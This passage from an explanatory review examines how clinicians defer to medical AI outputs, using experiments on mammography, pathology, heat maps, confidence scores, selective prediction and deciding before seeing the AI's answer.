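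A radiologist's own reading of the image works like that second test, and the same condition applies. This reading adds most when the radiologist forms an opinion before seeing the score, as radiologists did in Lehnen and colleagues' German study.

Some outputs have no good second test. A physician treating someone who cannot breathe may have no time for one, and no test can detect a deterioration that has not happened yet. Durán and Jongsma give the example of a program that predicts a dangerous infection in premature babies. To keep the baby safe, some physicians would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for the first symptoms because the drugs have side effects. In such a case the doctor may have to accept the tool's estimate of the risk, but must still decide what to do based on how bad each kind of mistake would be. Durán and Jongsma therefore hold that a doctor can be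 justified in believing a reliable result without being justified in acting on it.

### Models that doctors can read

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that high-stakes fields such as medicine should use models that people can understand from the start, rather than trusting opaque models or explaining them afterwards. A simple example is a score that adds points for age, blood pressure and a few test results, so a doctor can see how many points each contributed.

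*Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026), an article about machine learning in astronomy, summarises part of Rudin's case. She thinks "explainability" is a misleading word for the usual approach, in which developers build a second model to imitate an opaque one. Her proposal to use a readable model instead avoids the problem that Durán and Jongsma found with heat maps, because nobody has to check whether a separate explanation matches the model. Secrecy could still undo this benefit, since a points score does not help a doctor if the developer will not publish the points.

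Understanding how a tool works can help doctors catch dangerous errors. Rich Caruana and colleagues found that a neural network rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. Asthma patients did die less often, but only because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. People might have died if a doctor had used the score to decide who could go home. Caruana and colleagues preferred a readable model, in which they could find and change the entry for asthma.

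London replies that the neural network correctly predicted deaths among patients who received the usual care, and that the mistake would have been to use it for a different decision that nobody had tested. This is true, but a hospital can test a tool only for dangers it has thought of. With a readable model, a doctor could notice the odd entry for asthma without having suspected it beforehand.

The main objection to Rudin is that readable models may be less accurate. Caruana and colleagues did give up some accuracy. Durán and Jongsma ask whether allowing only interpretable models would defeat the purpose of using AI, which is to handle more data than people can. Rudin denies that accuracy has to suffer, and her position is most plausible for patient records, where each entry already means something to a doctor. It is harder to defend for mammograms, because a single pixel means nothing and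 developers turned to neural networks to find patterns that nobody knows how to write down as rules.

A fair comparison would measure the doctor and the tool together. A readable but slightly less accurate model could produce better decisions if doctors caught more of its errors, but it could also make them overconfident, and only experiments can show which happens. A readable model also wouldn't expose every false alarm, because a healthy patient can have every feature that adds points to the model's score.

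### Which of the doctor's tasks does opacity block?

Opacity that comes from complexity barely affects the first task, knowing the tool's general risks. The radiologists using the Philips machine needed to know that the program missed a third of the cancers there. Someone had to measure that rate, because the radiologists could not have learned it by looking at the model's weights.

A tool's opacity does little to prevent a doctor from telling the patient what matters. Durán and Jongsma argue that a physician has to explain what the possible treatments would mean for the patient, not how the algorithm works. That seems right for a diagnosis. Véliz and colleagues raise a harder case, in which an opaque program recommends a course of chemotherapy. The recommendation may reflect a judgement about how much pain is worth an extra month of life, and neither doctor nor patient can find that judgement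 to disagree with it. Even a diagnostic tool can contain a value judgement, because whoever sets the cut-off decides how many false alarms are acceptable for each cancer found. But the developer or hospital can disclose the cut-off.

Opacity does make it harder to judge whether a particular output is right, because the doctor can't examine the reasons for the output and reject it if they are bad. How much this matters depends on what other evidence the doctor has. A radiologist with a clear image, the patient's history and an ultrasound machine can often do without the tool's reasons. A doctor with a risk score, nothing to compare it with and no time for tests can know exactly how often the tool is wrong and still be unable to tell whether it is wrong in this case. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of the arguments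 on both sides, reaches a compatible conclusion. It finds a compelling case against opaque systems that act on their own, but not against every medical AI that does not provide explanations for its outputs.

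## How often do doctors accept wrong outputs?

Doctors may accept a wrong output even when they have other evidence to check it against. Experiments have found acceptance rates for wrong outputs ranging from well under 1% to about 80%. Much of this range comes from differences in what the researchers counted, though the doctors and tools also differed.

Researchers first described automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on an automated system, in aviation. It leads to two kinds of mistake. A doctor makes a commission error by following a wrong output, such as when they recall a healthy woman because software marked a harmless shadow. A doctor makes an omission error by missing something because the system did not flag it, such as a cancer in a mammogram with a low score.

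Roy, Rashid and Mia (2026) trace these terms to the psychologist Kathleen Mosier and colleagues in *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings*, and define a commission error more narrowly, as giving up a correct judgement for a wrong automated cue. This excludes mistakes the doctor would have made without any software, which few experiments can distinguish from mistakes the software caused.

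### Older software

Radiologists have worked with fallible software before. Computer-aided detection, an earlier generation of programs that marked suspicious spots on mammograms, spread widely in the United States, where insurers paid for it. Studies of hundreds of thousands of women later failed to find the expected benefit, as the Milan radiologist Filippo Pesapane recalls in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*

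Roy and colleagues summarise some of that research. In a large study by Fenton and colleagues, radiologists' overall accuracy was 0.871 with the software and 0.919 without it, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guesswork. In another study, wrong prompts made readers miss cancers they had found unaided. Povyakalo and colleagues found that the software raised sensitivity by 1.6 percentage points among the weakest readers and lowered it by 14.5 points among the six best. The best readers had more correct judgements to lose, and an average across all readers would have hidden much of the drop in their sensitivity.

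A 2012 review by Goddard and colleagues covered other kinds of decision support, mostly for tasks without images. In the studies it reviewed, clinicians gave up a correct answer for wrong advice at rates of 6% to 11%, according to *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026). That paper also cites a meta-analysis in which wrong advice made an incorrect clinical judgement 26% more likely. These figures are much lower than those from the best-known experiment on AI and mammograms.

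### Radiologists with wrong advice

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with help from what they believed was an AI system. The radiologists gave each mammogram a BI-RADS category, the standard grade that helps doctors decide what to do next. The system suggested the right category for each of the first ten mammograms, which gave the radiologists reason to trust it. It then suggested a wrong category for 12 of the remaining 40.

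| Radiologists | Number | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

An average inexperienced radiologist therefore graded only two or three of the 12 mammograms correctly, and an average very experienced one graded five or six. The very experienced group averaged more than 15 years of practice, according to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from RSNA, the society that published the study.

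The radiologists never read the mammograms without advice, so nobody knows how many of the 12 they would have graded correctly by themselves. The right suggestions probably raised their score on the other mammograms. The 60-point gap among inexperienced readers therefore combines the harm of wrong advice with the help of right advice. A wrong BI-RADS category is also not the same as a wrong diagnosis.

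Doctors may be inclined to agree with any advice, whoever gives it. In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) tested this with 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine. Each participant diagnosed eight chest X-rays using a short patient history and advice, which was right in six cases and wrong in two. Human experts had prepared all the advice, but the researchers told some participants it came from an AI and others it came from an experienced radiologist.

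Both groups of doctors were much less accurate when the advice was wrong, and labelling it as AI advice made no significant difference to their accuracy. Radiologists rated the advice lower when they thought it came from an AI, but wrong advice still misled them. Some of what researchers call automation bias may therefore be ordinary deference to advice. Gaube and colleagues point out that in practice doctors usually consult a colleague after looking at the case themselves, while software may give its answer first.

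About 28% of the radiologists misdiagnosed both cases that came with wrong advice, and another 28% diagnosed both correctly. Gaube and colleagues call the first group susceptible and the second critical. But with only two such cases per person, chance could produce nearly the same split. If every radiologist had a 50% chance of getting each case right, a quarter would get both wrong and a quarter would get both right. The figures are better evidence about the group as a whole, and imply that radiologists misdiagnosed about half of the cases with wrong advice and the other physicians about 62%. The gap in accuracy between right and wrong advice was largest for X-rays with an abnormality in a known blind spot, behind the heart or at the top of the lungs.

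*Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study of mostly nurses, found that participants accepted half of the incorrect recommendations, even though they trusted these less than the correct ones. It contrasts this with a 2025 study by Küper and colleagues, in which 223 dermatologists classified images and mostly relied on their own judgment. The dermatologists were specialists doing familiar work, which may explain the difference.

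### Physicians who could ignore the chatbot

In most of these experiments, doctors saw the advice whether or not they wanted it. Qazi and colleagues made it optional in a randomised trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. They recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o) as well as conventional sources. The researchers left the recommendations unaltered for half of the physicians and inserted errors into three of the six for the other half.

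About 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Three physicians who did not know which group a participant was in scored the answers for the diagnoses considered, the evidence for and against them, and the next steps proposed. Participants with unaltered advice averaged 84.9% and those with flawed advice 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points. Their first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with unaltered advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

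Those averages cover all six cases, but only three contained errors. If the physicians with flawed advice did as well as the others on the three unaltered cases, and the two sets of cases were equally hard, those physicians were right on about 62% of the altered ones. Some physicians never consulted the advice, so the effect on those who read the wrong advice was presumably larger.

The trial shows that a language model's errors can do damage even when physicians are free to ignore its advice. But it compared flawed advice with good advice, so it can't show how the physicians would have done with no advice. It also had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the training helped them. *Augmentation or erosion?* considers it plausible that fluent prose makes a language model's mistakes more persuasive, but found no study that tested this directly.

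### Cancers the software did not mark

In a screening clinic, an AI program's error may be a failure to mark a cancer. For *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) had ten readers from the NHS Breast Screening Programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, examine 60 mammograms without AI. Six weeks later, the readers examined the same mammograms with a commercial program from Lunit while cameras tracked their eyes. The program's errors were real, but the researchers chose the cases so that it would miss 14 cancers and wrongly mark 14 healthy women.

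For the 14 cancers the program missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without the program to 39% with it, or from about ten cancers to five or six. Because the same readers saw the same images with and without the program, this drop is much better evidence that the program changed their decisions than a comparison between easy and hard cases would be.

The wrong marks did no such harm. Among healthy women whom the program had marked, readers correctly cleared 21% when they worked alone and 39% when they could see the marks. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one normal mammogram on which six of the ten readers flagged something suspicious when unaided, but only two did with the program, even though it showed three marks. Those marks had scores of 10 and 35 out of 100, and these low scores may have reassured the readers.

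Both results could also mean that the readers had become more reluctant to recall anyone by the second round. Every reader worked without AI first, so the design can't fully rule this out. The eye-tracking data is some evidence against it. When the program had missed a cancer, readers paused on the image less often, 0.44 times a second instead of 0.47. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) quotes the researchers as saying that correct suggestions did not change how readers looked at the images. The difference is small, but it fits their explanation that readers searched less when the program had failed to highlight the right area.

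### Errors the AI caused and errors it failed to prevent

When a doctor's final answer matches a wrong output, the doctor may have abandoned the right answer because of the software, or may have been wrong already. Many studies do not separate these possibilities. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with radiology residents, counted any response that matched the AI's incorrect suggestion as automation bias, including mistakes the residents would have made without the AI.

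Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation*, provide data that can separate them. They built a program that classifies lung tissue on microscope slides and tested it with eight pathologists. Each pathologist diagnosed 658 cases twice, once with the program and once without, with a four-week break between rounds. The researchers randomly assigned who used the program first. This gave 5,264 pairs of diagnoses.

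The program was wrong in 120 of these pairs. With its prediction on the screen, the pathologists gave the same wrong answer in 93 of them, or 77.5%. By that measure they did about as badly as the inexperienced radiologists in the mammography experiment. But in 81 of the 93, the pathologist had also been wrong without the program. Only the other 12 were cases the pathologist had got right alone.

The program therefore caused at most 12 of the 93 errors and failed to prevent the other 81. The pathologists had trouble with the same slides as the program. Without help, they were wrong on at least 68% of readings of slides that the program got wrong, compared with 17% of readings overall, so their own reading was a weak check on the program's output.

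When pathologists had the right answer unaided, the program led them to a wrong one at least 31% of the time. They were wrong unaided in at least 81 of the 120 readings, so they were right in at most 39, and they lost the right answer in 12 of those. Those 12 are only 10% of all 120 readings, but that figure understates the problem because it includes readings where the pathologist had no right answer to lose.

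| What is counted | Number | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs that the pathologist's final answer matched | 93 of 120 | 78% |
| Wrong outputs that turned a right answer into a wrong one | 12 of 120 | 10% |
| The same errors, among wrong outputs where the pathologist was right unaided | 12 of at most 39 | at least 31% |
| The same errors, among all readings with the program | 12 of 5,264 | 0.2% |

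The 31% is the best measure of whether doctors can hold on to a correct judgement when software contradicts it. As a formula, counting only cases in which the AI is wrong:

AI-caused error rate = (cases right unaided but wrong with AI) ÷ (all cases right unaided)

Roy and colleagues use essentially this measure in their experiment on AI agents instead of doctors. A hospital can calculate it only if it records the doctor's first decision, the AI's result and the final decision, as *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends. The 0.2% is more useful for estimating how much harm a tool might add across a hospital's whole workload, and it is low mainly because the program was seldom wrong.

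For the learned-intermediary rule, however, the 81 errors matter too, because the rule relies on the doctor to reduce the danger to the patient. A patient with the wrong diagnosis is no better off even if her pathologist would have made the same mistake alone. When the program was wrong, the pathologists reached the right diagnosis in 26 of 120 readings.

In the other recent pathology study, experts switched from a correct answer to a wrong one after seeing a wrong AI estimate in about 7% of assessments, which sounds much more reassuring. Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. Laboratories need enough tumour cells for some genetic tests, so the researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of a 25% threshold. Experts switched to a wrong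 answer in 38 of the 560 assessments, and a correct AI estimate corrected them in another 29.

This 7% is a share of all assessments, including those in which the AI was right, so it doesn't show that doctors reject 93% of wrong outputs. It should be compared with the 0.2% in the table, not the 78%. By that measure the experts did far worse than the lung pathologists, probably because the experts' AI was wrong more often. It gave substantially inaccurate cell counts on about half of the images.

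Tumour percentages also let researchers measure how far an expert moves toward the advice, even when the answer stays on the same side of the threshold. The usual measure is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (AI's estimate − first estimate)

Rosbach and colleagues measured how far experts moved from their first estimate toward the AI's. An expert who first says 20%, sees the AI say 40% and settles on 30% has moved halfway, which is a weight of 0.5. The average weight was 0.51, using a version of the measure that always stays between 0 and 1. In earlier research that the paper cites, people typically moved about 30% of the way toward advice. Moving halfway is sensible if the adviser is as good as you are and reached its estimate independently. But the experts also moved toward inaccurate AI estimates, although not as far.

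Even a before-and-after comparison can overstate how many errors the AI causes, because doctors sometimes change their minds when they see a case again. An expert whose first estimate is 24% may well say 26% two weeks later without any advice. In the lung study, pathologists were right alone and wrong with the program in 32 pairs of readings, and in at least 19 of those the program had shown them the right answer. Measuring this inconsistency requires a group of doctors who read the cases twice without AI, which neither pathology study had.

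A shorter gap between the two decisions reduces the problem. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports an experiment led by Pesapane in which six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms. The researchers secretly shifted 30% of the AI's recommendations by one category. In half of the altered cases, the radiologists formed their own opinion before seeing the AI's. They changed a correct opinion to match the wrong advice in 61 of 180 readings, or 34%. When the AI's advice came first, they followed it in 65 of 180, or 36%. The 34% is close to the lung study's minimum of 31%, but this may be partly luck, since the tasks were different and both studies had few readers.

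### Experience and time pressure

More experienced doctors usually resist wrong suggestions better. In Pesapane's experiment, the least experienced radiologists followed wrong advice that came first in 41.7% of cases and the most experienced in 30.0%, although each group had only two people. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* found a sharper contrast among nine readers of brain scans. When the software marked aneurysms (bulges in a blood vessel) that did not exist, inexperienced readers judged the scan unremarkable in only 7 of 30 readings, compared with 19 of 30 without the software. Very experienced readers judged the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings both with and without it.

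Experience seems to help less when the software misses something. The highly experienced NHS readers still overlooked many cancers that they had found alone. An expert can inspect a marked vessel and recognise a normal variant, but without a mark there is nothing in particular to inspect. The old finding that computer-aided detection lowered sensitivity most among the best readers fits this pattern. The explanation is still tentative because no experiment has yet compared false marks with misses across a large number of junior and senior doctors.

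Inexperienced doctors also gain the most when the software is right. In the lung study, junior pathologists improved by 12.5 percentage points with the program and senior ones by 4.4. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* concludes from the wider research that "gain and risk concentrate in the same group". A hospital that gave a tool only to senior staff would avoid some errors but lose much of the benefit.

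Rosbach and colleagues found that experts who were more confident in their unaided estimates relied on the AI slightly less, while those who felt more confident when using the AI relied on it more. An experienced doctor's confidence may therefore be a good sign before the software gives its answer, but not afterwards.

Time pressure increases reliance too, though there is less evidence for this. Rosbach and colleagues put a ten-second countdown on half of the images. The experts gave up correct answers for wrong ones equally often with and without it, 19 times out of 280. But in those cases, their estimates were off by an average of 28 percentage points with the countdown and 19 without it. Across all cases, they also moved further toward the AI's estimates under the countdown, giving them an average weight of 0.54 instead of 0.48.

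The evidence for larger mistakes is weak because it comes from only 19 cases in each condition. Research outside medicine is divided, with some experiments finding that people rely on automation less when hurried. A countdown is also a poor imitation of a clinic, where pressure comes from a long list of patients and a doctor can choose which ones to spend time on. Software can add to that pressure, as the NHS readers took a median of 25 seconds over mammograms without marks and 34 seconds over those with four or more.

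### From the experiment to the clinic

The software in these experiments was wrong far more often than a hospital would tolerate. The advice was wrong in a quarter of cases for Gaube's doctors, 30% for Pesapane's radiologists and half for one group in the ChatGPT trial. Researchers need many errors because they can't wait for rare ones to occur, but doctors who keep seeing mistakes may become suspicious. If so, the experiments understate how often doctors accept a wrong output from a tool that is nearly always right. Paola Clauser, a Vienna radiologist whose editorial Hall quotes, fears that experienced radiologists who are used to a good system might overlook a change in its performance after a software update. Ten correct suggestions at the start of an experiment are unlikely to build as much trust as months of using such a system.

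Errors that researchers plant can also differ from those a program makes by itself. A planted error may fall on an easy case, where the doctor has a good chance of noticing it but may also be misled after starting with the right answer. The lung program's own errors fell mostly on cases that pathologists found hard. Experiments with planted errors may therefore overstate how often AI causes mistakes and understate how often doctors and AI are both wrong.

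Cancer was also unnaturally common in Pesapane's experiment, appearing in half of the mammograms. The researchers say their results show a weakness but don't estimate how often it matters in screening. Harvard professor Jeremy Wolfe, quoted in Diagnostic Imaging (2025), says that about 0.4% of women in a North American screening population have cancer, and that people miss more targets as targets become rarer. A radiologist who seldom sees a cancer may search even less carefully after an all-clear than the NHS readers did.

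Wrong answers in the experiment didn't hurt any patients, so participants may have taken less care than they would at work. Gaube and colleagues acknowledge that a web-based test can't fully capture the risk in a real decision. Participants also had fewer ways to catch an error, because a doctor with doubts about a written case can't examine the patient, order an ultrasound or ask a colleague to look. On the other hand, volunteers may concentrate better than a radiologist near the end of a long shift.

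Evidence from real patients is scarce, but the German screening study gives a rough idea of how often doctors accept false alarms. Transpara gave its top score to 1,121 women who had no confirmed cancer, and the panel recalled 322 of them, or 29%. This figure isn't a pure measure of automation bias, because the panel may have recalled some of these women for what a radiologist had seen, and further tests can be reasonable when the chance of cancer is 8%. The study has no comparable figure for low scores, which came too late to reassure the radiologists during their first reading.

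## Do explanations, training or interface changes help doctors catch errors?

A hospital that wants its doctors to catch more of the software's errors can change what the software displays, change when doctors see it, or train them better. Every such change carries the same risk. Doctors who become warier of the software in general will reject some wrong outputs, but they will also reject some right ones, and right ones are far more common. The overall effect depends on both:

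overall change in accuracy = (share of outputs that are right × change when right) + (share that are wrong × change when wrong)

If the software is right nine times in ten, a remedy that raises doctors' accuracy by 8 percentage points on wrong outputs but lowers it by 1 point on correct ones barely changes their overall accuracy. It may still be worthwhile if the errors it prevents are the dangerous ones.

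### How a heat map is made

Regulators and developers have discussed explanations more than any other remedy. Grad-CAM, which produces heat maps, is one of the two most common explanation methods in dermatology, according to a survey cited in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025).

Grad-CAM starts from a late layer of the neural network, where the network has reduced the image to a coarse grid. Each cell records how strongly various learned features appear in that part of the image. The method calculates how much the score for, say, pneumonia would rise if a feature became slightly stronger, and treats the answer as that feature's weight:

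heat in a cell = sum over all features of (weight of the feature × strength of the feature in that cell)

The program sets any negative cell totals to zero. It then stretches the grid over the X-ray and shows the areas that raised the score in warm colours.

Heat maps are imprecise partly because they are stretched to fit the X-ray. The Decoder describes heat maps of 14 by 14 cells laid over X-rays that are typically 2,000 pixels wide, so each cell covers a square about 143 pixels across. Those heat maps came from a 2022 test, led by Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard, that compared seven heat-map methods with human experts at locating the signs of ten conditions on chest X-rays. The heat maps did worse, according to Harvard Medical School's *Research suggests that compared with human clinicians, image heat maps underperform*. Rajpurkar concluded that they were "not yet reliable enough to validate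 individual clinical decisions", as Harvard Catalyst's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time* quotes him. Newer methods may produce sharper heat maps.

Even a sharper heat map would show only where the network found something, and the doctor would still have to guess what it was. A hot patch over the lower left lung could mean that the network responded to fluid, an old scar or a tube lying across the chest. A doctor who sees fluid there will probably assume that the network responded to it. Heat maps are also of little use for catching a cancer the software missed, because there is no raised score to trace back to the image.

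Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, argue that failures of this kind can mislead decisions about individual patients. Instead of relying on explanations, they want each model rigorously tested, both on data like its training data and on data from elsewhere, and they caution against making explanations a condition of clinical use. *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (2021) points out that many authorised devices use models nobody can interpret, so a rule requiring explanations would in practice require a second program to construct them afterwards.

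### The model that looked at the bones

An explanation could still be useful if it exposed a bad model. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested this with 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. The participants read about real patients with respiratory failure and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused it. Some of the AI predictions they saw came from a reasonably accurate model and others from models the researchers had deliberately biased. Half the participants also saw heat maps explaining the predictions.

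One biased model rated pneumonia as likely in any patient aged 80 or over. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* shows the model's heat map for a patient without pneumonia. The map highlighted the bones, whose density indicates age, rather than the lungs, but some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia.

Without AI, the participants were right 73.0% of the time. The table gives the change from that figure in percentage points.

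| | Prediction only | Prediction and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heat maps recovered about a fifth of the accuracy that clinicians lost with the biased models, and even that gain could be chance. The confidence interval runs from a further loss of 2.7 percentage points to a gain of 7.2, so a useful benefit is still possible, but heat maps that were good at alerting clinicians to the bias should have recovered more.

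This result is stronger evidence against heat maps than Rajpurkar's, because here the heat map showed what was wrong with the model and clinicians still missed it. Sarah Jabbour attributes this to clinicians having to understand both what a heat map shows and the explanation itself. The result also counts against Berz's view that heat maps can make complex models understandable.

Other tests of heat maps have mostly been disappointing. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heat map, but the gain from adding the heat map was not statistically significant. The review rated only eight studies, about 16% of those it assessed, as having a low risk of bias.

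The best counter-evidence comes from skin cancer. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), an eye-tracking study, reports higher diagnostic accuracy. In an earlier experiment, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, the system marked regions of the image and described them in words. Doctors could therefore see both the findings the software reported and their locations, which gave them specific claims to dispute. Dermatologists in that experiment became more confident and trusted the system more, but neither effect helps when the system is wrong.

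Ideally, explanations would raise confidence in right answers and lower it in wrong ones. *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool* studied software that recognises genetic syndromes from faces. When the AI was wrong, participants who saw explanations lost nearly three times as much confidence as those who saw only its prediction, but the estimates were too imprecise to be conclusive.

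### Reasons in fluent prose

In an experiment published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, Xu and colleagues compared four ways of presenting an AI's answer about a photograph of skin. Some participants saw only the answer and how confident the AI was. Others also got a heat map, a set of similar pictures or an explanation in words. The similar pictures all had the diagnosis that the AI had chosen, so they appeared to support its answer even when it was wrong.

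One network classified the photographs, and a separate language model, GPT-4V, wrote explanations to support the network's conclusions. When the network mistook a harmless but irregular mole for melanoma, GPT-4V cited the mole's asymmetry as a reason. GPT-4V rarely described signs that were absent from the picture, but it often relied on ambiguous ones.

The researchers asked 623 members of the public to tell melanomas from harmless moles. The AI correctly classified 10 of the 12 photographs each person saw.

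| What people saw | Change when the AI was right | Change when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer and confidence only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar pictures | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Every type of explanation made people follow the AI more, whether or not it was right. Written explanations produced the largest overall gain, 7.7 points, because this AI was usually right. If people reacted the same way to an AI that was right less than about 58% of the time, written explanations would leave them less accurate than the AI's answer alone would.

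The 153 primary care physicians in the study had the harder task of naming the disease from the photograph alone. Wrong AI outputs barely changed their accuracy, whatever explanation came with them. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes expertise as a "firewall", and some evidence supports this, since 320 medical students who did the same task deferred to the AI more than the physicians did.

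But the physicians named the right disease only 11.5% of the time without AI. At that rate, they would have had a correct answer to abandon in only about one in nine of the cases where the AI was wrong. The experiment is therefore a weak test of whether physicians keep a correct judgement, and it doesn't contradict the mammography and pathology experiments in which many doctors abandoned theirs.

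Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* reports that physicians gained most from the AI's answer without any explanation. Their accuracy rose by about 26 points with the answer alone and about 18 with the written explanation, although this difference could be due to chance. But physicians who read the explanations had a better sense of when they were right. The correlation between their confidence and accuracy was 0.49, compared with 0.08 without AI. This may be useful even if the explanation doesn't improve the diagnosis, because a doctor who knows that a diagnosis may be wrong can send the patient to a dermatologist.

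### Showing how sure the software is

A confidence score is easier to produce than an explanation. It is also easier to check, because a hospital can compare it with what later happened to patients. But doctors may not give it much attention. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) had 19 veterinary radiologists look for 33 possible findings in 40 X-rays of dogs. The software displayed a probability for each finding and a red triangle beside any that reached 60%.

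Radiologists who saw the software's output from the start reported 20% of the findings that it put at 55% to 59%, and 48% of those it put at 60% to 65%. The software's estimates for the two groups were close, and the radiologists could see the percentages, so the jump suggests that they were reacting mainly to the triangle. Removing the triangle and keeping the percentage might make them weigh borderline findings more evenly, but the experiment didn't test that.

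Confidence scores are also better suited to catching false alarms than misses. In Taib and colleagues' mammography experiment, low scores beside the software's false marks may have helped readers dismiss those marks. A cancer that the software hasn't marked has no score beside it. Transpara also scores the whole exam, but when the software overlooks a cancer, that score is low and tends to reassure the reader.

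Researchers recommend such signals more often than they test them. *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* (2025) found that AI could lead pathologists into errors serious enough to affect patients. It encourages using confidence scores, but says that learning how they affect trainees would take a dedicated long-term study. *Investigating physician trust in AI systems*, an article about Gaube and colleagues' chest X-ray experiment, also calls for research on how to communicate uncertainty. A standing reminder that the software can be wrong would be easy to add, but it would not help a doctor decide which output to doubt.

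### Keeping wrong outputs off the screen

Selective prediction software withholds an output that is likely to mislead, instead of showing it with a confidence score, and tells the doctor to decide without it. Developers have usually evaluated this approach by simulation, assuming that doctors who get no output will do as well as doctors who have no software.

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested that assumption with 259 clinicians, again using patients with respiratory failure. Each clinician judged three cases without AI and then six with it. For 125 clinicians, the AI displayed all its predictions, right or wrong. For the other 134, it withheld the bad ones and displayed the message "the model defers to you". The table covers only the predictions marked for withholding, nearly all of which were wrong.

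| | No AI | Wrong prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses | 63% | 53% | 62% |
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Unnecessary treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Necessary treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Diagnoses missed | 39% | 44% | 46% |

Withholding the AI's wrong predictions almost restored clinicians' diagnostic accuracy, but it reduced only one kind of mistake, unnecessary treatment, which fell back to its level without AI. Missed treatment remained as high as when clinicians saw the wrong predictions, and significantly higher than without AI. Missed diagnoses also rose, though the increase could be due to chance. Jabbour and colleagues note that in respiratory failure, undertreatment may do more harm than overtreatment.

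Clinicians may have taken a missing prediction as a sign that the patient didn't have the disease, even though they had all ticked a statement that the model "may or may not believe the patient has the condition". Or the predictions still on the screen may have drawn their attention to other diseases. A blank beside "pneumonia", for example, is easy to overlook when the next line shows a confident prediction of heart failure.

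The experiment also gave selective prediction an advantage that no hospital has, because the researchers used the correct diagnoses to decide what to withhold. They hid every wrong prediction, along with a few right ones to make the system less than perfect. A real system has to rely on its own uncertainty estimates, so it would show wrong predictions made with high confidence and withhold many correct ones. The 62% is therefore better treated as an upper limit.

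### Deciding before looking

A hospital can require doctors to record their own decision before they see the software's output. This can protect their judgement even if the hospital doesn't know which outputs are wrong. The German radiologists who worked with Transpara did this, but it is not clear how much it helps doctors catch errors.

Fogliato and colleagues tested whether veterinary radiologists catch more of the software's errors if they commit to their own findings before seeing its output. Eleven radiologists saw the output along with the X-ray, and eight had to commit first. For findings on which experts usually agree, those who committed first were right 66% of the time when the software was wrong, compared with 62% for the others. When the software was right, they were right 94% of the time, compared with 96% for the others.

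On those figures, the software would have to be wrong a third of the time before committing first improved overall accuracy. The groups were small and the estimates rough, but the trade-off clearly arose because radiologists who had committed first hardly ever changed their minds. They revised 70 of 10,560 judgements, or about 5% of those on which they and the software had disagreed. They resisted the software's errors partly by ignoring its advice altogether, and when they disagreed with it they were less inclined than the other group to ask a colleague. The extra step added no time, since both groups averaged about 190 seconds per X-ray.

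Pesapane's mammography experiment is less encouraging, because radiologists followed wrong advice almost as often when they had formed an opinion first as when the advice came first. In the dermatology study, the order made no significant difference to physicians' final accuracy, but it did affect how many were right only when the AI was right. With written explanations, that share was 19 percentage points higher when the AI's answer came first, so Xu and colleagues recommend that clinicians commit to their own answer before seeing the AI's.

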